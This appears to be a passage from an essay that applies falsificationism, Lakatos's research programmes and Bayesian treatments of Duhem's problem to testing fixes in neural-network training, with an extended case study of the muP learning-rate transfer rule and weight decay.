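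The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that cases like Mercury's showed a mistake in the simpler versions of falsificationism, which treat refuting a theory and rejecting it as the same thing. Even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, he wrote, scientists rejected it only because of Einstein's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his broader complaint that simple falsificationism makes too much of the history of science look irrational. By that standard, astronomers should have dropped Newton's theory because of Uranus's orbit, which would have left them no reason to look for Neptune.

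Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories over time instead. Scientists protect a core of central claims by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it, which he accepted as long as the changes keep leading to new predictions and some of them come true. He called such a research programme *progressive*, and one that only explains its failures after the fact *degenerating*. This is stricter than Popper's rule, which only requires a rescue to predict something new. Neptune passes both tests, but Vulcan passes only Popper's.

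The drawback of Lakatos's test is that it is slow. It could not have shown Le Verrier that he was wrong on the day he proposed Vulcan, and it can't help a team on the day its transfer fails. It becomes useful once the team has tried some corrections. If the team strengthens the penalty by a factor of 256 and the breakdowns stop, the correction has worked, as proposing Neptune did. If the breakdowns continue, and correcting the learning rate and then the code changes nothing, the same-cause claim starts to look like the problem. By then the team should also be looking for a rival explanation, because more proposals like Vulcan would not have explained Mercury's orbit.

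Falsificationists can answer the strong thesis, because there are principled ways to find out which assumption was wrong. But all of them involve further experiments, so Duhem's claim about the single failed run still stands.

### Why successes are not in the same trouble

A successful transfer also depends on auxiliary assumptions. Dethier's *How to do things with theory* points out that, on Duhem's picture, a false assumption also ruins a passed test, because the argument for the hypothesis then has a false premise. If that were right, Duhem's argument would give no reason to trust successes more than failures.

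Dethier thinks the picture is wrong, and that an auxiliary assumption has to be reliable enough for its job but need not be true. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, one way to test Newton's theory of gravity against Christiaan Huygens's was to measure how long a pendulum had to be, at different places on Earth, to take one second per swing. Experimenters calculated the strength of gravity from the length $l$ and the period $T$ (the time to swing there and back) with the formula

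$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 l}{T^2}.$$

The formula is false because the period also depends on how wide the swing is. The difference is negligible for narrow swings, so Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings narrow, and the formula's error did not weaken the test. In another of Dethier's examples, biologists detect natural selection by comparing a population with a model that assumes there isn't any. If selection is at work, that assumption is false, and the gap between the model and the population is the evidence for selection.

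False assumptions that do affect the result could in principle push it either way, but in most transfer tests they push it towards failure. A fix has to change a very complicated system in one particular way to work, and a false assumption hardly ever produces that change by accident.

In the penalty example, suppose the team's explanation is wrong and rounding errors cause the breakdowns. A penalty that is too weak won't stop them, and neither will one that an engineer calculated from the wrong tokens. Either mistake would produce a spurious success only if it happened to fix the rounding errors. But if the explanation is right, either mistake is enough to produce a spurious failure. A success can therefore also be evidence for the team's auxiliary assumptions. If the breakdowns stop, the code was probably correct and the penalty strong enough, whereas after a failure the explanation, the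 code and the penalty's strength are all in doubt.

This pattern can disappear or reverse. One case is when the predicted effect is easy to produce by accident, as when a mistake in the code also shortens every training step. Another is when success means *not* seeing something, as it usually does with a fix. If 80% of large runs break down without the penalty, a team that makes one run with a useless penalty has a one in five chance of seeing a stable run and calling it a success. Stopping the run too early or using a faulty detector can also produce a false success, because poor measurement can hide breakdowns as well as improvements.

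People also check failures more carefully than successes. When a fix fails, someone reviews the code and the learning rate and tries again, but when it works, the team usually moves on. Mistakes that spoil a good fix therefore tend to be found, while those that make a bad one look good tend to go unnoticed. Even if most mistakes initially cause failures, most of those left when a team publishes its results may be ones that made a fix appear to work.

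## When a failure is more informative, in probabilities

On the probabilistic view, a team can estimate two probabilities before a large run and use them to work out whether it would learn more from a success or a failure.

### Two chances of success

Let $s_1$ be the chance that the fix works on the large model if the same-cause claim is true, and $s_0$ the chance that it works if the claim is false. We can assume $s_1 > s_0$, because otherwise a success wouldn't support the claim.

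The usual measure of how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. A success favours the same-cause claim by a factor of $s_1/s_0$, and a failure counts against it by a factor of $(1-s_0)/(1-s_1)$. A ratio of 1 means the team has learned nothing about the claim.

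The failure therefore weighs more when

$$\frac{1-s_0}{1-s_1} > \frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $s_0(1-s_1)$, which is positive, gives

$$s_0 - s_0^2 > s_1 - s_1^2.$$

Moving the squares to one side gives

$$s_1^2 - s_0^2 > s_1 - s_0.$$

The left side is $(s_1-s_0)(s_1+s_0)$, so dividing by $s_1-s_0$ leaves

$$s_1 + s_0 > 1.$$

Each step is also reversible, so a failure is stronger evidence than a success if and only if the two probabilities add up to more than 1, and a success is stronger if and only if they add up to less than 1.

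Gradient clipping is a broad fix that helps with many kinds of divergence, so it might have a 95% chance of working if the team's explanation is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. By Bayes's theorem, a success multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by $0.95/0.6$, or about 1.58, while a failure divides them by $0.4/0.05$, or 8. A team that started at even odds would be 61% confident in its explanation after a success and 11% confident after a failure.

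So a falsificationist is right about tests like this one. But the failure is stronger evidence than the success here because the success is such weak evidence, and that weakness doesn't make the failure any more informative. Suppose the team finds a narrower fix, which still has a 95% chance of working if the explanation is right but only a 5% chance if it is wrong. A success now favors the explanation by a factor of 19, and a failure counts against it by the same factor. The narrower fix provides stronger evidence whether it works or fails, even though its failure is no longer more informative than its success.

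Medical tests are often informative whether the result is positive or negative. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, imagines a company that tries its tuberculosis test on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who don't. The test is positive for 997 of the first group and 2 of the second. A positive result then favours tuberculosis by 997 to 2, or about 500 to 1, and a negative result counts against it by 998 to 3, or about 330 to 1.

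### What doubtful assumptions do to a failure

The figure of 95% is generous to the team, because it leaves little room for mistakes in the code or badly chosen settings. We can put those in separately. Let $a$ be the chance that all the auxiliary assumptions hold, and suppose that if any of them fails, the fix has only a 10% chance of working whether or not the explanation is right. Then

$$s_1 = 0.95a + 0.1(1-a), \qquad s_0 = 0.6a + 0.1(1-a).$$

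| Chance that all assumptions hold | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.58 | 8.00 |
| 90% | 1.57 | 3.33 |
| 59% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.37 |

With five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, $a$ is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. At that value, a failure is no more informative than a success, and if $a$ is any lower, the success is more informative.

The effect of a success hardly changes because broken assumptions usually prevent success, as in the penalty example. If the team with five assumptions starts at even odds on its explanation, a failure lowers its confidence in the explanation only from 50% to 40%, but lowers its confidence that all five assumptions held from 59% to 26%. A success raises its confidence in the assumptions to 92%.

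This is Duhem's argument in numbers, which both support and limit it. A failure still counts against the explanation at every level of doubt in the table, but it loses more than half its weight when the chance of a broken assumption rises from zero to 10%. A team can therefore be fairly confident in its setup and still overrate what it learns from a failure.

The pattern holds only if broken assumptions lead to failure. With a faulty detector that misses most breakdowns, the fix might instead have a 90% chance of appearing to work. If there is a 50% chance that the detector is faulty, a success has a weight of only 1.23, while a failure has a weight of 3.33. A team that doesn't trust its setup therefore has to ask whether its likely mistakes would make the fix appear to work or appear to fail.

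### Bold and cautious conjectures

A prediction has a low $s_0$ when it is unlikely to come true if the explanation is wrong. Suppose the chance of success is 60% if the explanation is right, because the large run is hard to set up, and 5% if it is wrong. A success then favors the explanation by a factor of 12, while a failure counts against it by a factor of only 2.4. The failure is weaker evidence because it would have a 40% chance of happening even if the explanation were right.

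In his textbook *What is this thing called Science?* (1999), the philosopher Alan Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He says it is a mistake to think that science advances mainly when experiments refute bold conjectures, and that Popper "needs to be corrected on this point". He argues that the significant advances come from "the confirmation of bold conjectures or the falsification of cautious conjectures". His examples of the first include the discoveries of Neptune and radio waves. For the second, he cites Bertrand Russell's proof that naive set theory, which rested on principles that looked almost self-evident, contradicts itself.

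The other two combinations teach us little. Kepler speculated that the five regular solids explained the spacing of the planets' orbits. He was wrong, but nobody treats the refutation as a landmark in physics. We would also learn little if iron extracted by a new process expanded when heated, like all other iron.

Whether a conjecture is bold depends on when it is made. Chalmers calls a conjecture bold if it is unlikely given the *background knowledge* of its day, meaning the theories that scientists generally accept at the time. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism was bold in 1864 but is ordinary physics now. Similarly, the prediction that normalizing queries and keys would stabilize a very large network was much riskier before many developers had done it.

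Chalmers's boldness is a property of the conjecture, while $s_0$ is a property of the prediction. A bold conjecture usually comes with a risky prediction, but not always. Someone who blames cosmic rays for a model's instability and predicts that a lower learning rate will help has combined a bold conjecture with a very safe prediction. To account for both, we also need $p$, the probability the team assigned to the explanation before the test.

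The overall chance of a success is $P(W) = p s_1 + (1-p)s_0$, where $W$ again means that the fix works. By Bayes's theorem, a success raises the probability of the explanation from $p$ to $p s_1 / P(W)$. Subtracting $p$ and simplifying gives the size of the rise, and the same steps give the size of the fall after a failure:

$$\text{rise} = \frac{p(1-p)(s_1-s_0)}{P(W)}, \qquad \text{fall} = \frac{p(1-p)(s_1-s_0)}{1-P(W)}.$$

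The numerators are the same, so the result the team expected less always moves its belief more. At even odds, $P(W)$ is the average of $s_1$ and $s_0$, which is more than a half exactly when $s_1+s_0$ is more than 1. So at even odds, this measure and the likelihood ratio rank the same result as more informative.

The probabilities match Chalmers's description of his cases. A conjecture that starts at 5% and makes the bold prediction above rises to 39% after a success but falls only to 2% after a failure. A conjecture that starts at 95% and makes the safe prediction from the clipping example rises only to 97% after a success but falls to 70% after a failure.

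The two measures can disagree when the starting odds aren't even. Suppose the team is already 90% sure of its explanation and makes the bold prediction. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, with a weight of 12 compared with 2.4. But the success raises the team's confidence by only 9 points, to 99%, because the team was nearly sure already, while the failure lowers it by 11 points, to 79%.

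Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, points out that the ordinary probability scale can mislead people here. If the chance that a hypothesis is false triples from 5% to 15%, the probability that it is true falls from 95% to 85%, which looks minor. If the chance that it is false triples from 25% to 75%, the probability that it is true falls from 75% to 25%, which looks disastrous. Dorling therefore recommended using odds. Odds are better for judging how strong a piece of evidence is, since people with different starting opinions can agree on the factor by which it changes the odds. The change in probability is better for predicting how much a particular team will change its mind.

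Both measures improve on counting how many explanations a result rules out. In the earlier example with five equally likely explanations, removing the garbled documents ruled out four rivals if it worked and only the team's own explanation if it didn't. If the removal instead has a 95% chance of working under the team's explanation and a 5% chance under each rival, the two results weigh the same, at 19 each. A success still moves belief in the team's explanation more, because that belief starts at only 20%. It rises to 83% after a success and falls to 1% after a failure.

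### Dividing the blame

After a failure, a team also wants to know which of its assumptions to suspect. Evidence can bear differently on a hypothesis and on the auxiliary assumptions behind the prediction, though some philosophers deny this. Sober shows it with a second, slightly worse tuberculosis test. A man tests positive, and nobody knows which of the two kits the clinic used. The result strongly favours tuberculosis either way. But it is almost no evidence about which kit was used, favouring the better kit by 997 to 990 if he has the disease and the worse one by 5 to 2 if he doesn't.

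The best-known attempt to divide blame in a real scientific case is Dorling's. Astronomers had noticed that the moon seemed to be very gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and they counted it as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams, who had also predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. With the mistake corrected, the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up an auxiliary assumption, that effects such as friction from the tides were too weak to matter. (If the earth's rotation slows down, the moon appears to speed up.)

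Dorling tried to show that this was reasonable. Let $T$ be the relevant part of Newton's theory, $A$ the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects are negligible, and $E$ the observed acceleration. He gave $T$ a starting probability of 0.9 and $A$ one of 0.6, treated the two as independent, and estimated how probable $E$ was in each case:

- If $T$ and $A$ are both true, $E$ is impossible, so its probability is 0.
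- If $T$ is false and $A$ is true, $E$ has some tiny probability $\varepsilon$, because hardly any rival theory predicted it either.
- If $A$ is false, $E$ has probability $50\varepsilon$, whether or not $T$ is true.

The rest is arithmetic, which Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out in full. If $T$ is true, the probability of $E$ is $0.4 \times 50\varepsilon = 20\varepsilon$. If $T$ is false, it is $0.6\varepsilon + 20\varepsilon = 20.6\varepsilon$. So

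$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 20\varepsilon}{0.9 \times 20\varepsilon + 0.1 \times 20.6\varepsilon} = \frac{18}{20.06} \approx 0.897,$$

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1 \times \varepsilon}{20.06\varepsilon} \approx 0.003.$$

The probability of Newton's theory drops from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the assumption about the tides drops from 0.6 to 0.003. The failure gives a likelihood ratio of $20.6/20$, or 1.03, against the theory. The abstract of Dorling's original 1979 paper, reproduced on PhilArchive, describes this as "astonishingly little effect".

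The theory's higher starting probability matters much less than it seems to, as Dorling shows in his later paper. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067, so the assumption still takes nearly all the blame. The factor of 50 is what protects the theory. Dorling estimates that only about 2% of the credible alternatives to Newton would have produced an acceleration of roughly the right size without a contribution from the tides. Since most of the rivals failed too, the failure gives people little reason to prefer them.

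The same observation had been much stronger evidence when it looked like a success. Laplace's result seemed to match both the direction and the size of the acceleration, and Dorling thought a theory had about a 1 in 20 chance of doing that by luck. That precision multiplied the weight of the success, but it cancels out of the calculation for the failure.

Things go differently when the rivals predicted what actually happened. Marx expected workers' living standards to fall over the long run under capitalism, and most other theories expected them to rise. When they rose, Dorling argues, Marx's theory could not escape as Newton's had. In the simplest case of this kind, where the result is no surprise unless the theory and the assumption are both true, the odds on the theory are multiplied by the probability that the auxiliary assumption was false:

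$$\text{new odds on } T = P(\neg A) \times \text{old odds on } T.$$

If the assumption was 90% likely to be true, a failure cuts the theory's odds to a tenth of what they were. In a transfer test, this applies when the fix is narrow and no rival explanation predicted that it would work.

Dorling also found experiments that contradicted a prediction but still supported the theory behind it. Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. They found the effect they expected, but its size was off by a factor of two, which relativistic quantum mechanics later explained. Physicists rightly took the result as strong support, because one so close to the prediction would have been very unlikely without such currents. Similarly, a team might predict that a fix will end all breakdowns and find that it ends half of them. If the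 rival explanations predicted no improvement at all, the result may still support the team's explanation, and recording it as a plain failure would discard that evidence.

### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that solutions like Dorling's beg the question against people who think the blame can't be divided. The probabilities Dorling uses for $E$ already reflect everything the observation implies about Newton's theory, including how badly its rivals did. Strevens wanted to isolate the effect of learning only that the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption are not both true.

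Call the hypothesis $h$ and the assumption $A$. If the two are independent, then

$$P(h \mid \neg(h \wedge A)) = \frac{P(h)\,(1-P(A))}{1 - P(h)\,P(A)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the assumption is false, which is the only way the hypothesis can still be true after the failure. The denominator is the probability that the hypothesis and the assumption are not both true.

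Suppose the hypothesis starts at even odds. If the assumption was 90% likely, a failure lowers the hypothesis's probability to $0.05/0.55$, or about 0.09. If the assumption was only 50% likely, the probability falls to $0.25/0.75$, or about 0.33. A team that checked its assumptions carefully should therefore take a failure much more seriously, because it has less reason to blame the setup.

The formula is attractive because it needs no estimate of how rival theories would have done, but this is also its weakness. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem by making an assumption far stronger than it looks. Strevens treats the experimental result as if the only information it carried about $h$ were that $h$ and $A$ are not both true. For that to be correct, the result must be exactly as probable when $h$ is true and $A$ is false as it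 is when $h$ is false.

In the lunar case those probabilities were $50\varepsilon$ and $20.6\varepsilon$. If we put Dorling's starting values into Strevens's formula anyway, the final probability of Newton's theory is 0.78 instead of 0.897, and that of the assumption about the tides is 0.13 instead of 0.003.

The simplification fails for gradient clipping too. Suppose clipping is certain to work if the explanation is right and the assumptions hold, has a 60% chance if the explanation is wrong and the assumptions hold, and has a 10% chance if an assumption is false. If the assumptions are 90% likely to hold and the explanation is 50% likely to be right, a failure lowers the explanation's probability to 0.17, while Strevens's formula gives 0.09. The formula lowers it too far because it ignores that most of the rival explanations also predicted that clipping would work. For a narrow fix that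 every rival predicted would fail, the formula is nearly exact, and it is another form of Dorling's rule about multiplying the odds. Fitelson and Waterman are right that the simplification is strong, but a team can check whether it roughly holds before relying on it.

Gershman uses this kind of calculation to defend people who keep their beliefs when the evidence seems to go against them, which psychologists often treat as a flaw in human reasoning. If someone had good reason to trust a theory and little reason to trust an assumption, blaming the assumption can be the correct response.

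### Whether the numbers justify anything

Mayo calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem" because Dorling already knew the astronomers' conclusion and had to find probabilities that led to it. If the probabilities of the theory and the assumption were swapped, the same calculation would count against Newton's theory instead. So in her view the calculation reconstructs the astronomers' conclusion but doesn't show that it was justified. Showing that would require a reason to accept the probabilities, which was the problem Duhem started with.

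She also doubts that anyone could supply them. Giving Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody had thought of. Someone also has to imagine how strongly the astronomers would have expected the acceleration if they had not already observed it. Sober also worries about subjective probabilities. If they only describe what someone believes, they give nobody else a reason to blame one assumption rather than another.

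Dorling partly answered this by arguing that his conclusion didn't depend on exact figures, since the assumption about the tides loses most of its credibility even if it starts at 0.99. But in that case Newton's theory falls to 0.75, well below 0.897. Varying the starting probabilities also doesn't help if the factor of 50 is wrong. Even Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian reasoning as a method for science, suspects that Dorling's solution would not have impressed Lakatos.

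Mayo's criticism is convincing for the lunar case but less damaging to a team that does the calculation *before* a transfer test. Two engineers who disagree about what a failure would mean can write down their numbers and may find that they disagree only about the learning rate, which one thinks is 90% likely to be suitable and the other 50%. They still won't know who is right, but they will know what to check. Some of the inputs can also be measured, such as how often similar fixes have transferred before.

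The hardest number to justify is $s_0$. It is the chance of success if the explanation is false in *any* way, so it has to cover rivals that nobody has proposed. According to Mayo, the philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this kind of probability was impossible to estimate because we would have to predict the future course of science. He proposed comparing one explanation with one named rival at a time, which a team can do easily enough. If clipping has a 95% chance of working under the faulty-documents explanation and 5% under the rounding explanation, a success favours the first over the second by 19 to 1. Clipping also has a 95% chance of working under the overshooting explanation, so a success doesn't help to decide between overshooting and faulty documents. With this method, the team learns which of its candidates is doing best, but not whether the right one is among them.

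### Severe tests, and two ways to doubt an assumption

Mayo's own proposal is to rely on severe tests, which don't require starting probabilities. A success counts as passing a severe test only if $s_0$ is low. A value of 5% would be low enough, but the 60% for clipping is too high.

The same standard applies to failures, though people are less inclined to use it there. If a team concludes from a failure that its explanation is false, that claim must also pass a severe test. It does so only if the fix would very probably have worked had the explanation been true. With five assumptions at 90% each, the fix has about a 40% chance of failing even when the explanation is correct, so rejecting explanations on that basis would be very unreliable.

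In these examples severity and likelihood ratios lead to much the same advice, but they differ on what to conclude about the assumptions. Mayo distinguishes between having evidence that an assumption is false and lacking evidence that it is true. Dorling's final figure of 0.003 fits the first case, since it makes the assumption about the tides almost certainly false. But the astronomers had only lukewarm evidence for that assumption to begin with, and she thinks the anomaly by itself put them at best in the second case. They weren't entitled to blame Newton's theory, because they hadn't ruled out an effect from the tides, but they didn't yet have enough evidence to blame the tides either.

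A Bayesian can reply that if Newton's theory was well supported and almost no rival could explain the acceleration, then the anomaly *was* evidence about the tides. Astronomers had used much the same reasoning to infer both Neptune and Vulcan, and they had to look for the planets to learn that only Neptune existed.

Mayo recommends direct checks of that kind. One of the results from the 1919 eclipse expeditions disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. He was known to favour Einstein, which made supporters of Newton more suspicious. He and others answered with a detailed analysis of the data that pointed to the mirror, and their argument did not rely on how strongly he believed in relativity.

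If a team's fix fails on a large model and the team never checked whether the learning rate suited that model, it can't attribute the failure to either the explanation behind the fix or the learning rate. If it repeats the run at a lower rate and the fix works, while a run at the same lower rate without the fix still breaks down, it has positive evidence that the original rate caused the failure.

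## Fixes that transfer for a reason other than their explanation

In the formulas above, $s_0$ is the probability that a fix works on a large model even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Falsificationists tend to expect $s_0$ to be high, while people who stress how many things can spoil a fix expect it to be low. A rule for setting learning rates that language model developers have relied on since 2021 shows how high it can be, and how long that can go unnoticed.

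### Carrying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one

The best learning rate for a network usually changes with its *width*, the number of values each layer passes to the next. Searching for it again at full size is usually too expensive. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's Maximal Update Parameterization, or muP, is a set of rules meant to make that search unnecessary. A developer tunes a narrow network, converts its learning rate with a formula, and uses the result on a wide one. In this example, the unwanted behaviour is that the best rate changes with width, and muP is the fix. The transfer succeeds if the converted rate is the best one for the wide network.

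Many transfers have succeeded. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yang and his coauthors validated muP on transformers of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and that a later study went up to 10 billion. *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites several open language models that used muP and points to hints that two commercial models, GPT-4 and Grok, used it too.

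The explanation for muP concerns how strongly each training step affects a layer. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, put it in one equation. A layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights $W$ to produce outputs $Y$. A training step changes the weights by $\Delta W$, which changes the outputs by $\Delta Y$, and

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta Y \rVert}{\lVert Y \rVert} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W} \cdot \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}.$$

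The double bars denote overall size. The *alignment ratio*, $\alpha_{\Delta W}/\alpha_W$, compares the effect of a weight change on the outputs with the effect of the weights themselves, each relative to its own size.

This ratio might depend on width because each output is a sum of $C$ products of a weight and an input, where $C$ is the width. Untrained weights are random, so about half of the products are negative, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only as $\sqrt{C}$. A training step on one example changes the weights in proportion to that example's inputs, so the products then all have the same sign and their sum grows as $C$. muP's core assumption is that the alignment ratio therefore grows as $\sqrt{C}$.

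Suppose a network becomes $m$ times wider. If the assumption holds, the ratio grows by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, so each step must change the weights by a proportion $\sqrt{m}$ times smaller to keep the outputs changing at the same pace. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient, but a wider network starts with weights that are $\sqrt{m}$ times smaller. An unchanged learning rate would therefore make the proportional change $\sqrt{m}$ times *larger*. Correcting for both factors gives muP's rule for AdamW:

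$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{m}.$$

A rate of 0.008 at width 128 becomes 0.0005 at width 2,048.

### The assumption fails early in training

Kosson and colleagues trained language models with the same design as Meta's LLaMA, each 20 blocks deep, at five widths from 128 to 2,048. The widest had about a billion parameters. Each run lasted 20,000 steps of about a million tokens, or 21 billion tokens. They used muP's learning-rate rule without its other changes to the network, because earlier work found that this simpler version transfers as well or better.

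The alignment ratio initially depended on width, as muP assumes, but it quickly fell. Halfway through training, it was close to 1 in every layer at both width 128 and width 2,048. Under muP's assumption, it should have been about 11 at width 128 and 45 at width 2,048.

The likely reason is that the assumption suits a training step based on a few examples, while language models are trained on very large batches. In the runs by Kosson and colleagues, each step averaged the contributions of 1,048,576 tokens. For any one token, its own contribution has the full effect described above. Each other token's contribution has a random effect that is about $\sqrt{C}$ times weaker, but in a batch of $B$ tokens these effects add up to a total that grows as $\sqrt{B}$. At width $C = 2{,}048$, the combined interference is about $1024/45$, or 23 times as strong as the token's own contribution. When interference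 dominates, the update is no better aligned with the inputs than random weights would be. This estimate treats the tokens' gradients as unrelated. They are much more similar at the start of training, which is why the assumption holds for a while.

If the ratio is about 1 at every width, a wide network needs the same proportional changes to its weights as a narrow one, and muP makes the wide network's changes too small. muP often works anyway, and Kosson and colleagues traced its success to *weight decay*, a routine part of training that most people see as a way to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.

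### Two ways to scale weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Training steps also make the weights grow, and after a while growth and shrinkage balance. In a simple model, each step adds $\eta^2$ to the average squared weight $\rho^2$, and decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\rho^2$. They balance when $\rho^2 = \eta/2\lambda$, which gives a proportional change per step of

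$$\frac{\eta}{\rho} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

Once the weights reach this balance, only the product $\eta\lambda$ matters. When muP divides $\eta$ by $m$, a developer can do two things with $\lambda$:

- *Standard scaling* leaves $\lambda$ alone. The product falls by a factor of $m$, so the proportional change settles at a level $\sqrt{m}$ times lower. That is exactly what muP prescribes.
- *Independent scaling* multiplies $\lambda$ by $m$. The product stays the same, and so does the proportional change. Early steps are still smaller in a wide network, but the difference disappears as the weights approach their balance.

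Standard scaling therefore follows muP's theory from beginning to end, while independent scaling abandons it partway through. If the alignment ratio really grew with width throughout training, standard scaling ought to give the better transfer. The base learning rates that gave the lowest validation loss went the other way:

| Width | Independent weight decay | Standard weight decay | No weight decay |
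|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

These are the rates before muP divides them by the width multiple, so perfect transfer would give the same number throughout a column. With standard decay, the best base rate rose eightfold from the narrow network to the widest. After division by 16, the widest network's actual rate was 0.004, which is half the narrow network's rate and eight times the rate muP would have given by scaling from the narrow network.

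With standard decay, the widest network reached a loss of 2.798 at its own best rate, no worse than the 2.801 it reached with independent decay. But a developer who had tuned only the narrow network would not have found that rate.

The column without weight decay shows a partial success that muP's assumption also does little to explain, since the assumption failed in those runs too. Without decay to shrink them, the weights grow until their size comes mostly from past updates. The weights and each new update are then both proportional to the learning rate, so it cancels out of the relative change. Wide and narrow networks therefore make similar relative changes, though less reliably than with independent decay.

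Another experiment removed these complications. Kosson and colleagues used an optimizer called LionAR, which holds the size of the weights fixed so that the learning rate directly sets their proportional change, and they applied no correction for width. In runs of 100 steps, the best learning rate fell as the network widened, much as muP predicts. In runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps, it hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that muP's theory describes little beyond the start of training, although the widest network did not do best in the 100-step runs, and the researchers are unsure why.

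### muP as a form of warmup

Most training runs begin with *warmup*, a period in which the learning rate climbs from zero to its full value. muP with independent decay has a similar effect. In a network 16 times wider, the first steps make proportional changes 16 times smaller than they would without muP, and the gap closes as training goes on. For a constant learning rate and weights that start at their balanced size, the factor at step $t$ is

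$$s_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (m^2 - 1)(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}}},$$

which starts at $1/m$ and rises to 1. In the real runs it rose faster than this. Kosson and colleagues concluded that for long runs this extra warmup is the only practical benefit of muP's learning-rate rule.

If they are right, a developer should be able to drop the rule and lengthen the warmup. An ordinary linear warmup was a poor substitute. Even when it took up half the run, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at width 128 to 0.004 at width 2,048. Kosson and colleagues suspected that a linear warmup raises the rate too fast early on, before the alignment ratio has fallen. They tried two curved schedules that start at $1/m$ of the usual rate, one of them copied from the formula above. With either schedule, the best rate was 0.008 at all three widths they tested. The widest model's training loss was 2.800 with one and 2.808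 with the other, compared with 2.792 for muP with independent decay.

The replacement worked well, but the curved schedules needed some tuning and were a little less stable at high learning rates. In image-recognition networks called ResNets, the extra warmup was unnecessary, although independent decay still transferred better than standard decay.

### What the successes concealed

Since 2021, each team that successfully transferred a learning rate to a wider network has gained only weak evidence for muP's explanation, because the transfer could also work if the explanation was wrong. It worked with independent weight decay, which undid muP's scaling, and to some extent with no weight decay. It could work in a short run, because muP's assumption holds early in training. It could even work when the best rate changed with width. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*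 (2025), Nikhil Ghosh, Denny Wu and Alberto Bietti found that with the Muon optimizer the best rate shifted noticeably, but the loss was so flat around it that the narrow network's rate was still nearly optimal.

Transfer succeeded with independent weight decay, even though muP's explanation implies that independent scaling should spoil it by making the proportional changes in wide networks too large for most of the run. Everyone counted this result as a success for muP, when it was a failed prediction of muP's explanation. Nobody seems to have noticed before Kosson and colleagues, because few people would think to derive a prediction about such a minor setting. Which scaling people use can depend on their software. The original version of AdamW shrinks the weights by $1-\lambda$, which amounts to independent scaling, while PyTorch's default uses $1-\eta\lambda$.

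The variant that failed was more useful. Several groups, including Wortsman and colleagues, had reported that learning rates transferred well only with independent weight decay, and Blake and colleagues made it part of their standard recipe. But most people treated this as advice about settings. They kept muP's explanation and changed an auxiliary assumption about weight decay. The change worked, and it passed both Popper's test and Lakatos's stricter one, but muP's explanation was still wrong.

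This history partly supports the falsificationist view. Years of successful transfers left the gap hidden, and a puzzling failure led to its discovery. But the failure had been public for some time without refuting anything. It helped expose the gap once Kosson and colleagues asked why one variant failed when the other worked, and measured the alignment ratio directly.

### How much of muP's theory this refutes

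muP's theory is about what happens as networks become infinitely wide. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, list the conditions behind it. The number of training steps must stay finite as the width grows, the updates must align fully with the inputs, and the amount of data must stay fixed. Real training runs break all of these. They take many more steps than the network is wide, and developers usually give a larger model more data.

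So the results at widths up to 2,048 contradict the claim that the theory explains why learning rates transfer between networks of the sizes people train, though they don't contradict any theorem about infinite width. A defender could correctly reply that the approximation will improve as networks get wider if the batch size stays the same. But for a batch of a million tokens, the simple model of interference suggests that the width would also have to approach a million for the approximation to hold, unless the tokens' gradients were strongly aligned.

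The theoretical case for learning-rate transfer was also weaker than its reputation. Soufiane Hayou points out in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) that the original argument was heuristic, and that he knew of no earlier proof for networks with several layers. He defines transfer as the best learning rate converging to a positive constant as width grows. Proving this doesn't establish whether a particular network is wide enough for the constant to be a good guide. Kosson and colleagues also rely on a heuristic. They assume the best learning rate stays the same across widths if the outputs change at the same pace, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

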